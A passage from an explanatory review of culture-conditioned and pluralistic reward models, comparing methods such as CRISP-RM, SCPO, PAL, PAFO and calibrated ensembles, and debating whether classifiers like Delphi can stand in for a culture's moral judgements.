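| Skywork | 3.52 | 24.0 |
| CuSiR | 3.08 | 24.5 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.6 |
| CRISP-RM and norm classifier | 3.86 | 60.3 |

The table does not quite support the idea that ignoring culture caused the fall from 56.2 to 24.0. Skywork improved the NormCompass score, and CuSiR caused almost the same fall on CultureForest even though its judge saw the norm when marking the cultural part. The fall also remains when the team leaves out badly formatted answers. Using Skywork only to choose among 16 answers lowered the score by about 1.6 points. Perhaps long training against either reward taught the policy to give a kind of answer that CultureForest's checker marks down regardless of cultural merit.

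CRISP-RM avoided this collapse with all three policies the team trained, though its gains varied. On CultureForest, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model gained 11.9 points and Qwen3-8B gained 0.01. Training with CRISP-RM alone lowered answer quality in scenes where the original policy had already identified the norm clearly. The norm classifier reduced that loss.

### Whether CRISP-RM uses the culture, and whose labels it learned

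One of the team's examples is a farewell at a German workplace, where the norm is to open a present on receiving it. One answer recommends opening it in front of the group. Another recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private, which is polite but breaks the norm. CRISP-RM scored the first answer higher, while general reward models scored the second higher. In 71 similar comparisons between answers matched for style and length, CRISP-RM was also more consistent than the general models at ranking the answers correctly.

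This is good evidence that CRISP-RM responds to more than politeness, but it could have recognised Germany from the scene rather than the culture label. The team deliberately filled its scenes with cultural clues, and each scene belongs to one culture, so the model can fit the training data without learning to reverse a ranking when only $c$ changes. None of the main experiments changes the label alone. A direct test would move the farewell to an office with no national clues and compare the scores when $c$ is Germany with those when $c$ is a country where people open presents later.

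Some cultures also had much less data than others. Before the team trimmed the test set, China had 624 scenes, while the Netherlands, Ukraine and Vietnam had 168 each. At eight pairs per scene, each of those three could have contributed at most 1,344 pairs. The published averages combine all 19 cultures, so they could hide poor results for those with less data.

GPT-5.6 Sol labeled both the training and the test data, so some of the gain on NormCompass may come from learning how that model tends to label. CultureForest is a more independent test because it uses a different checker, though it too relies on written norms. Lee and colleagues point out that when a judge model's verdicts are used as training data, its cultural leanings carry over to the model trained on them.

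To check the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, two people marked 100 answers. Their agreement with it (0.73) was slightly higher than their agreement with each other (0.70), but both saw the norm before marking. The result shows that the judge applies a stated rule much as people do, but not whether people in the 19 cultures accept the rule or would prefer the higher-marked answer.

*CuBEs* (2026) describes a better way to choose a judge. Its researchers had 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, rate 31 short texts each, then looked for the AI judge whose ratings best matched the participants'. Five people are too few to represent a country, but their ratings can reveal a judge that fails badly there. Such checks are needed, since *JuICE* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges did poorly outside English and often gave middling scores in languages with little training data.

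### Judges that write their criteria first

A generative judge can write out the cultural standard it is applying before it gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training method for this, Think-as-Locals, along with CARB, a benchmark of cultural knowledge. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes criteria suited to the culture, and then picks an answer. It gets the culture from the prompt, not from a separate label.

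Training gives the judge a reward with two parts. It receives $+1$ for the right verdict and $-1$ for the wrong one. It also receives a reward for useful criteria, which measures how much the written text $z$ raises the probability of the right verdict $j$. For a verdict of one token, the unit in which language models write, this is

$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\log p(j\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)-\log p(j\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

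Suppose the judge has a 0.6 probability of giving the right verdict on the plates if it writes nothing first. If writing that presents in Japan should not come in fours raises the probability to 0.9, the criteria score $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. If writing about gift wrap lowers it to 0.5, they score about −0.18.

This training raised the small judge's score in three of CARB's languages from 62.6% to 78.8%, above the 76.0% scored by Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without the training. Most of the gain probably comes from the training data. A rival reasoning judge of the same size reached 75.5% when the team retrained it on the same data, so the method itself accounts for about 3 of the 16 points. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained with Think-as-Locals reached 84.3%.

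The team also removed the rewards one at a time. Accuracy fell most without the reward for correct verdicts. Removing the reward for criteria made the judge's output less stable and its length more erratic. In a separate test, the trained judge responded less to surface changes, such as a missing country name, and more to changes in cultural content, especially when it wrote out its criteria.

Written criteria have a practical advantage over a bare score because a reader from the culture can object to them. But the second reward measures only whether the criteria help predict the label, so a crude generalisation about Japanese people would also earn a reward if it led to the labelled answer.

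### Following a profile or a set of examples

A country label leaves the model to work out which customs and values matter. A developer could instead supply the values directly, and *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models follow them. The study took 18 value profiles from World Values Survey respondents and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, such as whether answers should be warm or cold, long or short. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 real user prompts, and the answers in each pair differed in values, style or both. Four generative judges and two trained reward models had to pick the answer that suited the profile.

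With no profile, accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full profile, about 200 statements of values and four of style, the best model reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the team kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with those statements. The gap still suggests that the models mainly struggled to find the relevant statement among 200. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

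Ghate and colleagues tested six models on pairs in which one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When the instructions set no priority, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile contained only four value statements and four style statements, so the number of value statements was not the cause. Without a profile, the models also leaned towards secular answers. A devout user could therefore state her values and still receive a secular answer because its tone suited her.

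These results suggest giving a reward model the relevant norm whenever someone can identify it. "The couple avoid presents in fours" is much easier to apply than "Japan" or a long description of the couple.

Another option is to show the model example judgements. The judges in Voir Dire, the set of American and Chinese pictures, did not learn either group's taste from five example ratings, but they had not been trained to learn from examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a model to do so in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, placing one to 16 example pairs before each pair it had to score. Even when they reversed the examples to favour harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy. Ordinary reward models gained nothing from seeing examples.

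The team also tried reversing the preference in only a fraction of the examples. With 64 examples, the share of new moral dilemmas on which the model followed the reversed preference differed from that fraction by 7.6 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for representing divided populations, but a model can follow the majority on 70% of dilemmas and the minority on 30% without predicting a 70–30 split on any of them. The researchers did not test the method on cultures. If it works for them, a group could steer a reward model with a few dozen judgements instead of many thousands.

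### Predicting choices in Brazil and India

Most of these tests measure knowledge of norms or adherence to a profile. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts what individual people chose. It trains a separate model for each of five countries and also gives each model the person's ethnicity, age, gender, education and politics. PALMs shows what a model can learn about a country given a lot of data, but it is not one model for all cultures.

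The data came from Community Alignment, the large preference dataset from five countries, and ranged from 92,348 pairs for France to 192,696 for India. For each pair, a language model wrote explanations of why such a person might prefer the chosen answer, using five frameworks from psychology and cultural research. The models received these explanations as context during training but did not have to reproduce them. In use, each model writes its own explanation before it chooses.

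On PRISM, the separate dataset of chatbot ratings, the Brazilian model predicted 68.7% of choices, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash given the same personal details. For India, the figures were 64.2% and 59.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and the models miss about a third of people's choices. The Indian result is based on PRISM's small Asian sample.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the country, because the models also differ from Gemini in their training data and explanations. Surveys of personality, cultural norms, values and morality give some indication. Compared with the same training without explanations, training with them raised the match with Indian respondents from 0.65 to 0.74 and with Brazilian respondents from 0.59 to 0.62, on a combined measure from 0 to 1. Dey and colleagues translated all the training data into English, so the models may not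 have learned preferences that depend on how something sounds in Hindi or Portuguese.

### Stereotypes

A model told to judge for Japan may apply a generalisation about Japan to someone it doesn't fit. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their model to make assumptions about a person's behaviour from cultural identity alone. Part of the risk comes from how they prepared the norms. When a quiz question asked what was uncommon in a country, they instructed the language model to write the answer as something to avoid. But plenty of uncommon behaviour offends nobody, such as a visitor eating breakfast in a restaurant in a country where few people do.

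PALMs carries a similar risk because a language model generated the reasons for people's choices from their demographics. Dey and colleagues describe these explanations as plausible, not as facts about anyone's inner life. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites earlier findings that such persona descriptions capture only part of how people vary, and that the choice of persona can change a model's judgements about norms.

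Leaving out the culture to avoid stereotyping does not make the model a neutral judge. Without a profile, the models in EVALUESTEER leaned secular, which amounts to assuming that everyone is secular. A developer can reduce stereotyping by treating the culture as a starting point and letting anything the user says override it. If the user says that the couple in Osaka collect sets of four, the model should rank the four plates first. The developer can easily test this by adding such a fact to the prompt and checking that the ranking changes.

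### Flattened opinion

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six language models on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries, then asked each model to answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. They scored the models' answers on alignment, meaning how closely they matched those of the real respondents, and on diversity, meaning how much they differed between people from different countries.

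Training raised every model's alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but it lowered diversity from at least 17.5 to below 11, compared with 37.9 among the real respondents. The models also used fewer options than people did, averaging between 1.1 and 1.7 per question, compared with 3.6. On one question about trusting people of other nationalities, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. For one Nigerian persona, training lowered a Qwen model's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6, even though the model's average alignment rose.

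The alignment score itself can favor a model that ignores minority views within a group. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes matches a random member 60% of the time, while a model that answers yes 60% of the time matches only $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time.

These models answer surveys and are not reward models. Training a reward model on individual choices does not push it to erase the minority view, but CRISP-RM's data contain only one verdict per pair. That verdict always favors the answer with the higher mark, as if everyone in the culture agreed. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement should therefore keep individual labels and test whether the model predicts the share of people who prefer each answer, as well as which answer ranks higher.

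### People with several cultures, and who chooses the label

A label with one value per person also does not work for people who have lived in more than one place. PRISM, which Oh and colleagues used, records country of birth and country of residence separately, and the data do not determine which should be $c$. The user's own culture is also not always the relevant one. When someone in Ohio asks about a present for a couple in Osaka, the couple's culture matters more.

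A model can combine cultures when the right one is uncertain. If $w$ is the probability that the Japanese standard applies, and $1-w$ the probability that the American one does, the predicted share choosing the five plates is

$$0.80\,w+0.35\,(1-w).$$

This is above one half whenever $w$ exceeds one third, so the five plates are the better choice even when the American standard is somewhat more likely. The calculation handles uncertainty about which culture applies, but it does not describe someone raised in both, who may have habits that neither country's average would predict. A few examples of that person's own judgements would probably be more useful than any mixture of culture labels.

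The scores also depend on which categories the developer offers. The CRISP data include labels such as Zulu and African American, which the team counted under South Africa and the United States in its statistics. If a developer offers only country names, such differences within a country will not affect the score.

If the developer guesses the label from a user's language or location, the user may never learn which standard the model applied, and so cannot correct it. Asking the user avoids this but requires personal information. Ghate and colleagues argue that systems that build user profiles need explicit permission and should let people inspect and delete what is stored. They also warn that the same techniques could push users towards an ideology. Often the developer doesn't need a stored profile, because the chatbot can ask who the present is for and whether there are any customs to respect.

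## Separate models for separate cultures, and models that keep disagreement

A culture-conditioned model such as CRISP-RM still gives each culture a single ranking. A developer can instead train a separate model for each country, or keep several possible scores for the same output so that disagreement remains visible. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What the developer stores | Labels it needs | How the system chooses |
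|---|---|---|---|
| One model per country | A reward model for each country | Each annotator's country | Uses the model for the relevant country |
| Learned groups | A reward model for each group | Which labels came from the same person | Trains one policy to serve the worst-off group |
| Shared prototypes | A few typical tastes and each user's mix of them | Which labels came from the same person | Scores outputs for that user |
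| Range of scores | An average and a spread for each output | Ordinary preference pairs | Uses the average or the low end of the range |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several reward models, each with a weight | Several people's votes on each pair | Shows several answers, lets the user choose, or draws one at random |

### Fine-tuning for one country at a time

Oh and colleagues start with a general reward model, which they call the global model, and train a copy of it on one country's preference pairs from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), changes which pairs the copy learns from and how much each pair counts.

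The first change is a filter that removes pairs the global model already predicts well. Write $r_g$ for the global model's score, $y_c$ for the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected. The team keeps a pair only if

$$\sigma\big(r_g(x,y_c)-r_g(x,y_r)\big)<\tau.$$

Setting $\tau=0.5$ keeps only the pairs that the global model gets wrong. The tuned version uses $\tau=0.7$, which also keeps pairs on which the global model weakly agrees with the annotator, for a total of 58% of the data.

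The second change gives each remaining pair a weight,

$$w=\min\!\big(e^{(r_g(x,y_c)-r_g(x,y_r))/\beta},\,1\big),$$

and multiplies the usual loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,w\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A pair has a weight of 1 if the global model agrees with the annotator. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher than the chosen one, and to 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

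The table shows how often each model picked the answer that people in the test set had rated higher. Each model started from a small OpenAssistant reward model. The team left out countries with too few participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, whose views it treats as the majority's.

| Country | Global model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
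| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. SCPO adds 1.3 points on average, or 0.6 before tuning, and these gains are small compared with the uncertainty. Judging from the published percentages, Mexico had only 122 test pairs, so each of its accuracy figures has a standard error of at least 4 points. The team's reported error margins are smaller because they cover only variation between training runs, not the choice of test participants.

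An accuracy of 63%, where guessing would give 50%, does not necessarily mean that the model has misjudged the country. The model is tested on people whose labels it was not trained on, so it can use only what compatriots have in common. If opinion on every pair split 63 to 37, a model that always matched the majority would score 63%. Some pairs are almost ties, such as two answers about cheating in exams that a Chilean participant scored 94 and 93. So 63% could come from a good model of a country where people often disagree, or from a mediocre model of one where they mostly agree. PRISM data can't be used to tell which, because participants rarely judged the same answers.

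It is also unclear how much of the gain is cultural. When the team started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, average accuracy was 62.6% before any country-specific training, 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% with the best version of SCPO. A better general model is evidently almost as accurate without data from the country as with it. The OpenAssistant model may mostly have learned preferences that PRISM participants share across countries. Testing the Chilean model on Canadians and the Canadian model on Chileans would help settle this.

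SCPO did better on a second test, which compared the models' scores with each country's answers to opinion surveys. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, though Australia's fell slightly. The team ran this test only for countries where SCPO had done best on PRISM.

### Whether the strongest disagreements are mistakes

SCPO's weighting can discount labels that reflect a local taboo as much as labels made by mistake. For example, if the global model scores a set of four plates 3 points above a set of five, about 20 Japanese labels preferring the five plates carry the same weight as one label that agrees with the global model.

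Some of the labels that Oh and colleagues discount look like errors. One participant highly rated an answer about slicing a cheesecake, even though the answer ended in stray computer code. But the global model makes mistakes too. When a Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese, it strongly favoured a reply that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the user. The participant preferred an ordinary answer, but the formula gives this sensible label a weight of only 0.002.

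The team also reports accuracy on the pairs where the global model's choice differs from the annotator's. Tuned SCPO got 28.7% of these right and ordinary fine-tuning got 27.4%, so SCPO learned little more about what sets a country apart. On the remaining pairs, where the global model was already right, SCPO's accuracy works out at about 88%. A high score on the disputed pairs can hide poor overall accuracy. Filtering without weighting got 63.0% of them right but only 46.9% of all pairs, because every training pair taught the model to reverse one of its original predictions.

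When the team instead gave more weight to stronger disagreements, average accuracy fell to 56.6%. This seems to support discounting them, but the alternative weights had no upper limit, so a few odd labels could have dominated training. The pair about learning Japanese, for example, would have counted about 500 times as much as an ordinary pair. New Zealand did best with a much gentler discount ($\beta=4$), and the team suggests that a steeper one may remove useful information there.

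Repeated labels would be a better guide than the global model. If nine out of ten people in a country choose the five plates, that label should get full weight, no matter how low the global model scores that choice.

### Groups learned from the labels

A method doesn't need country labels if it can find groups of like-minded annotators by itself. MaxMin-RLHF, the training method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed along with their impossibility theorem, finds these groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability, then retraining each model on the annotators assigned to it. The developer has to set the number of groups in advance and know which choices came from the same annotator.

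The method then trains a single policy. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward. In the film-review experiment, where most simulated users wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text, the resulting policy wrote text that was both positive and short.

In a larger experiment, the team used GPT-4 to simulate users with two opposing sets of preferences. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. The grouping method assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

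The team tested the trained policies on three pairs of opposing groups, using GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the untrained model. MaxMin-RLHF won 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for every group. Policies trained with a single reward model on data split ten to one between majority and minority groups won only 45% to 46% for the minorities. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its groups from equal numbers of users, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal numbers. Its gains over that baseline were 0.8 to 8 points, measured on only 50 prompts.

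Real annotators would also be harder to group than GPT-4 following one of two scripts. The method separates people by whichever difference best explains their choices, which may be a preference for long answers rather than culture. Japanese and American annotators who both like long answers could end up in the same group, and that group's reward model would average their views on the number four.

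### Shared prototypes and hidden user variables

People do not have to belong to exactly one group. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, or typical tastes. The method places answers and tastes in the same mathematical space, where a person prefers the answer closer to their own ideal point. With $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the ideal point of user $i$ is

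$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_{ik}=1.$$

If one prototype represents a preference for blunt answers and another a preference for gentle ones, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point closer to the first. All users' labels help train the space and the prototypes, so the model only has to estimate $K$ weights from a new user's choices.

PAL works well when the differences between people are large and simple. One test used generated pictures with colour filters added, and two groups of artificial users who preferred different colours. PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of their choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that used one set of preferences for everyone. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one.

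Chen and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain little disagreement because annotators followed strict instructions. In one dataset of generated images, for instance, users disagreed on only 6% of the training pairs that more than one user had labelled. Too few labels per person could produce the same result. In their simulations, using several prototypes lowered accuracy when each user had supplied few choices.

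*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which replaces the weights with a hidden variable. One network turns a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, and the reward model uses this list to score answers. VPL doesn't require a label for the user's culture, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

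Knowing who the user is does not guarantee good predictions for people with unusual tastes. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 users who each liked one of five writing styles. Three of the styles were each preferred by only 5% of users. VPL correctly predicted 77.2% of choices by users with common tastes but only 30.9% by those with rare ones. It did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model on both groups. Users with common tastes supplied most of the training signal, much as they do in a pooled model.

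PAFO first trains a model on everyone's preferences, then trains copies of it as specialists, one for each minority group. It combines the specialists by training a final model to reproduce the score gap that the relevant specialist gives for each pair, while also fitting the original labels. This final model receives a user identifier and examples of the user's past choices, so it needs group labels only during training.

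| Model | Users with rare tastes | Users with common tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model before PAFO | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO improved predictions for rare tastes without making them worse for common ones, which is an advance on simply giving minority labels more weight. But the specialist still predicted rare tastes 8 points better, so combining the models into one loses some accuracy on those tastes. All the users were artificial and perfectly consistent, which makes them more uniform than any real culture. One type, for example, always wanted literary writing and so preferred rhyming advice on job hunting.

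### Keeping a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for data with hidden context, keeps one model but has it predict a range of scores for each output. In the simpler version, the model gives output $y$ an average $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and the chance that a random annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

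where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose two such models score two presents, a set of four plates and a serving bowl. Model A learned from people who feel much the same about the plates, and model B from people who disagree strongly about them. Both models give the plates an average score of 1 and the bowl an average of 0.5. The standard deviation for the bowl is 0.5 in both models, but for the plates it is 0.5 in model A and 2 in model B.

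| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, plates | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average score, bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted share preferring the plates | 76% | 60% |
| Score that 99% of people exceed, plates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Score that 99% of people exceed, bowl | −0.7 | −0.7 |

A developer who uses the average will choose the plates with either model. A developer who uses the low end of the range will choose the plates with model A but the bowl with model B, because some people in model B's population strongly dislike the plates.

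The labels can reveal this spread even if we don't know who gave them. A 60% share could also mean that everyone finds the two presents about equally good, so the evidence has to come from other comparisons. Suppose a half-used candle has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Model A predicts that almost nobody will prefer the candle to the plates, while model B predicts that about 7% will. If the plates beat the bowl only narrowly and sometimes lose even to a used candle, they probably divide people.

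Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The outputs explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected hidden disagreement in the combined data. A version that predicts a probability for each of several score levels scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of the trick prompts when it used the average score. Using the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead cut this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

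The team did not test cultures, where using the low end of the range would be a less obvious choice. Using it gives a small group something close to a veto, which is more appropriate when an output insults them than when they simply don't like it. Careless labels also widen the range. And because the model stores a separate range for each output, it cannot show that the people who dislike the four plates are the same people who dislike a picture of four fish.

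### An ensemble that matches the vote

Keeping several complete reward models preserves such connections. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an ensemble of models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for an answer is the total weight of the models that score it higher:

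$$\hat p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer $y_1$ matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a set of four plates to a set of five, models with a total weight of 0.6 should too. The method works without data on who voted, but it needs several votes on each pair.

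A small ensemble can be nearly calibrated for much the same reason that a small poll can be informative. An ensemble that copies the rankings of $k$ randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$ in any vote share, so 25 people give a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even when the exact vote shares are known. The team therefore adds models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones and then readjusting the weights.

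On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes better than any single ranking could. Ensembles win this comparison easily because it treats a single ranking as predicting unanimous votes. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict that 60% of people will prefer one answer, by scoring it slightly above the other. The ensemble's advantage appears in policy training, where a developer can train a separate policy on each member, whereas a policy trained on the single score leans towards the majority's answer.

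The members of the ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the annotators prefer a gift of four plates to a gift of five, and half prefer blunt answers to gentle ones. The people who prefer four plates may all prefer blunt answers or all prefer gentle ones. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so the labels cannot show which combination is real. A member of the ensemble could therefore combine Japanese views on presents with Dutch views on bluntness.

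Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme members without losing much calibration. This could exclude a small culture's preferences, but the threshold for "extreme" is high when people disagree a lot. If even the best single ranking conflicts with 25% of annotators' judgements, a member counts as extreme only if it conflicts with more than half of those judgements. A member representing a culture that differs on unlucky numbers but agrees on most other things would not be removed. SCPO's weights, by contrast, discount each unusual label even if the annotator agrees with the global model about everything else.

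The system can show the user an answer from each policy, merge the answers into a consensus, use the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice suits stories and pictures, where variety is welcome, but it would work poorly for advice on a present for a couple in Osaka.

### Small samples and one output for everyone

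All these designs need more information about disagreement than a pooled model does, and the data are often sparse. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites guidance that surveys of people's choices should have about 200 respondents per subgroup, while SCPO accepts any country with more than 20. Nowak's own model is meant to combine many cultures' judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid first, using eight sets of preferences. So far it has been trained only on data from an artificial population, and the real survey had collected only 206 responses from 12 people, all during internal testing.

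Models trained separately from scratch must also each relearn what all cultures share. SCPO avoids this by starting every country's model from the same global model, and PAL avoids it by sharing one space among all users. The disadvantage is that a shared starting point passes on its leanings, as base models do.

Overlapping identities make the shortage worse. Brodkey and colleagues point out that $K$ groups can require up to $2^K$ models if each combination of groups needs its own. Ten groups could require 1,024 models, and 50,000 comparisons spread evenly would leave about 49 for each.

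Even with plenty of data, separate scores do not settle what to do when one output has to serve everyone. A chatbot can use a different model for each user, but a hotel that gives all its guests the same present cannot. Suppose 60% of its guests come from culture A and 40% from culture B, and the two cultures' reward models give these scores:

| Present | Culture A | Culture B | Weighted average | Lower score |
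|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plates | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.40 | −1.0 |
| Five plates | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| Serving bowl | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.5 |

A majority vote selects the four plates, the average selects the five plates, and the rule that protects the worst-off group selects the bowl. The last rule still depends on how the developer lines up the two scales. If all of culture B's scores were 1 point lower, that rule would select the five plates.

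## Whether a classifier can stand in for a culture's norms

A hotel that uses reward models to pick one present for all its guests is deciding for people who never agreed to that method. Even if the scores correctly predicted every guest's opinion, a guest could still ask why the hotel should decide this way. This objection matters little for presents, but a great deal for a filter that controls which answers a whole country may see. Two classifiers trained on American norms show how easily people treat a prediction of others' judgements as a judgement in itself.

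### Two classifiers of right and wrong

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each character's name labels the behaviour as good or bad. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained language models to tell good behaviour from bad. The best model labelled 90.8% of held-out sentences correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the strip's labels only 81.8% of the time.

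The model predicted the comic's labels better than people did, perhaps because it had learned the habits of the comic's writers as well as American manners. It did less well on sentences from a 1928 book of story plots, which American crowdworkers had labelled. Without further training, it was right 74.1% of the time. Judging from the published figures, always choosing the more common label would have been about as accurate, but it would have missed every sentence with the rarer label, and the model found about half of those.

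Frazier and colleagues state that their models reflect American norms, and suggest retraining them on labelled data from other value systems. A developer would first have to choose that data, and a state schoolbook, a religious tale and a popular cartoon from the same country may each praise different conduct. The team also warns that someone could produce a model that favours bad behaviour by swapping the labels, so that Goofus becomes the good example. That model could be just as accurate on its own labels, so accuracy alone does not make a classifier's judgments worth following.

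In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers. Most of these came from Social Chemistry, a dataset whose annotators were largely White American women. Delphi reads a short description of an action and replies with a phrase. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On held-out examples, its replies matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time.

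Delphi's outputs also reflected some norms of other cultures. It labeled greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

Members of the public sent the online version of Delphi more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's initial publicity called it a "moral machine", but visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States.

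### Whether predicting a judgement is judging

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model replying "it's wrong" makes a moral judgement whatever its makers intend, because the reply states how people ought to act. They also object to averaging people's moral views. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues deny that morality has an answer of this kind, and point out that the average view often just reflects the majority or the status quo.

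Their third objection is that nobody answers for a model's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but a model recombines thousands of workers' judgements into new verdicts that none of them has seen. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call such models "unsafe at any accuracy" because the models close off the debate through which people form and revise their ethical views.

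Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published the most common moral views in many countries since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's replies can be read the same way, and they oppose using the model to make real decisions. They also reject the charge that conflicting judgements are useless for building a consistent ethics. Moral philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions, then revise both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit together. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium.

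The comparison with a survey works for some uses. "Most American annotators would call this rude" is a fact about people, and a reader can believe it and still disagree with the annotators. Talat and colleagues therefore overstate their case if they mean that every prediction of a moral judgement is itself a moral judgement. But Delphi's output was "it's rude", with no indication of whose opinion this was or how many people shared it.

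Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for machine-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games. Both groups applied Delphi's judgements rather than only reporting them, as a survey would. Developers nearly always use reward models this way. When a score determines which answers a policy learns to give, users never see a report of anyone's opinion that they could disagree with.

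### A model that predicts everyone perfectly

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on selected scenarios. Suppose a model passed every such test and could predict, without error, the verdict each person in Osaka would give today on any question.

A hospital there asks whether its new wing should have a room 4, and the model correctly predicts that 60% of residents would object. The hospital holds a public meeting anyway, where a nurse explains that gaps in the numbering slow down emergency teams. Some residents change their minds, and now only 45% object. If the hospital had followed the model's prediction, it would not have held the meeting that changed the majority view.

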